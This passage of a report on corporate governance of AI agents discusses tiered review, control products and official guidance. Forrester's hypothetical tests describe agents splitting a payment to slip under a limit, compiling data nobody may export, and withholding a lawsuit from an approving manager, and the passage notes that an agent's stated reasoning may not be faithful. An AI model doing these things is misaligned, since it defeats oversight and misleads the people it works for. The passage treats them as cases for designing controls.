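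These approaches work better together. IMDA reports that the pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle an impact assessment, and those at the top a closer technical review. MSD also requires software enforcement before it allows agents at the highest levels, but it was still building this when IMDA published its report. Most companies could reasonably have a central team set a few firm prohibitions, business teams own their agents, and software enforce the limits set by both.

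### Do the controls reach the agent's plans?

Critics argue that many governance products control everything around an agent and leave its plans unexamined. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* makes the argument with five hypothetical tests that current products struggle to pass:

- An agent with a limit of $1,000 per payment pays $5,000 in five transfers.
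- An agent opens 200 customer records one at a time and compiles a database that nobody has permission to export.
- Five agents each contact the same customer on one day, although company policy allows one contact.
- An agent asks a manager to approve a vendor but leaves out a lawsuit and a failed quality audit.
- An agent asked for the cheapest suitable cloud provider recommends one that costs 40% more because it is quicker to set up.

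Software could catch the first three without reading any plan, by counting payments per invoice, records per day and messages per customer. Forrester describes a product that ties each payment to an invoice number and accepts only one payment per number. This would stop the split payment, but not ten false invoices with different numbers.

Counting doesn't help with the misinformed manager or the expensive cloud provider. A company could fill in the approval form directly from its supplier records so that the agent couldn't leave out the lawsuit, but that would work only if someone had thought to include a field for lawsuits.

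Some products write the plan themselves and give the agent one approved step at a time, which Forrester says removes much of the reason for buying an agent. Others check the agent's plan before work starts, which helps only if the agent then follows it. Outside vendors might not reveal their agents' plans, and IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning might not faithfully explain what it does.

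The criticism is right that checking actions one by one is not enough, but that doesn't mean companies should mainly inspect plans. Checks on totals and results are often simpler, and they work even when an agent's stated plan is misleading.

### What official bodies ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give deployers the most cautious advice. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

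The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its approach. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers industry standards, open protocols and research into agent identity, and NIST promises "voluntary guidelines". *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

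NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the closest guidance to the stop and recovery drills. Its ten practices include shutting down unwanted activity, strengthening containment before a restart, and contacting affected parties and the government. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents (which American agencies now call "super intelligence" agents), but it may also apply to deployers.

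The software security group OWASP lists the most critical security risks in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. The list helps a company work out how someone might attack its agent, but a company can secure an agent without making anyone responsible for it.

Singapore's framework gives the most organisational detail. Like the cyber agencies' guidance and NIST's ten principles, it recommends a separate identity for each agent, narrow access, human involvement when the stakes are high, and records that the agent can't change.

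The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept less risk than IMDA does, and would probably not want an agent to pay suppliers yet. IMDA includes a case study of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total payment, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details. The case supports the view that good design can make a dangerous task acceptable. But the cyber agencies warn that gaps in current testing methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A company that lets an agent pay suppliers anyway could at least set the daily limit at a sum it can afford to lose.

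Companies are not legally required to follow any of these documents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The chair supplier couldn't use any of the documents to demand to see its customer's register, but it could require a register entry before granting access to its database. A court might also treat widely shared advice as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

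### How ready companies are

In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 21% of 3,235 respondents reported a mature governance model for agents. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues had described organisations using agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code, and argued that safe use increasingly depends on whether governance can keep up.

On its own, the 21% figure is weak evidence of a dangerous gap. A company that runs no agents has little reason to build a mature model for governing them, so the figure would be more informative if it covered only companies that use them. Deloitte also sells advice on governance, which gives it an interest in finding that companies lack it.

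Self-reported maturity also reflects a company's confidence as much as its practice. A company with no register of its agents may not know how many it has, and so may rate itself highly, while a better-prepared company may rate itself lower because it has just run a drill that went badly.

Questions about specific practices are harder to answer with a guess, so the share of organisations that run agents on shared keys, which Otsuka and colleagues cited in 2026, is more useful. The share of agents with a named owner and the number of minutes it took to stop each agent in its last drill would be even more useful.

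There is little evidence that these measures reduce harm. IMDA's case studies mostly describe what companies did, and the results they report are mainly savings of money or time. Dayos cut its annual licence costs by $121,000, and Cyber Sierra's agent reduced a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but neither account compares the number of harmful errors before and after. One company, the blockchain firm Stability Solutions, also didn't follow IMDA's advice to give agents the minimum access they need. According to its case study, its 26 internal agents have access to as much company information as possible.

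There is better evidence for some individual controls, such as the checks on saved skills that Mao and colleagues tested, but no comparable experiment has tested owners, registers or drills. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often can't agree on how to measure how often even a single agent fails. A company with hundreds of agents could still learn something by introducing drills in a random half of its departments and comparing the length and cost of incidents in the two halves over the next year.
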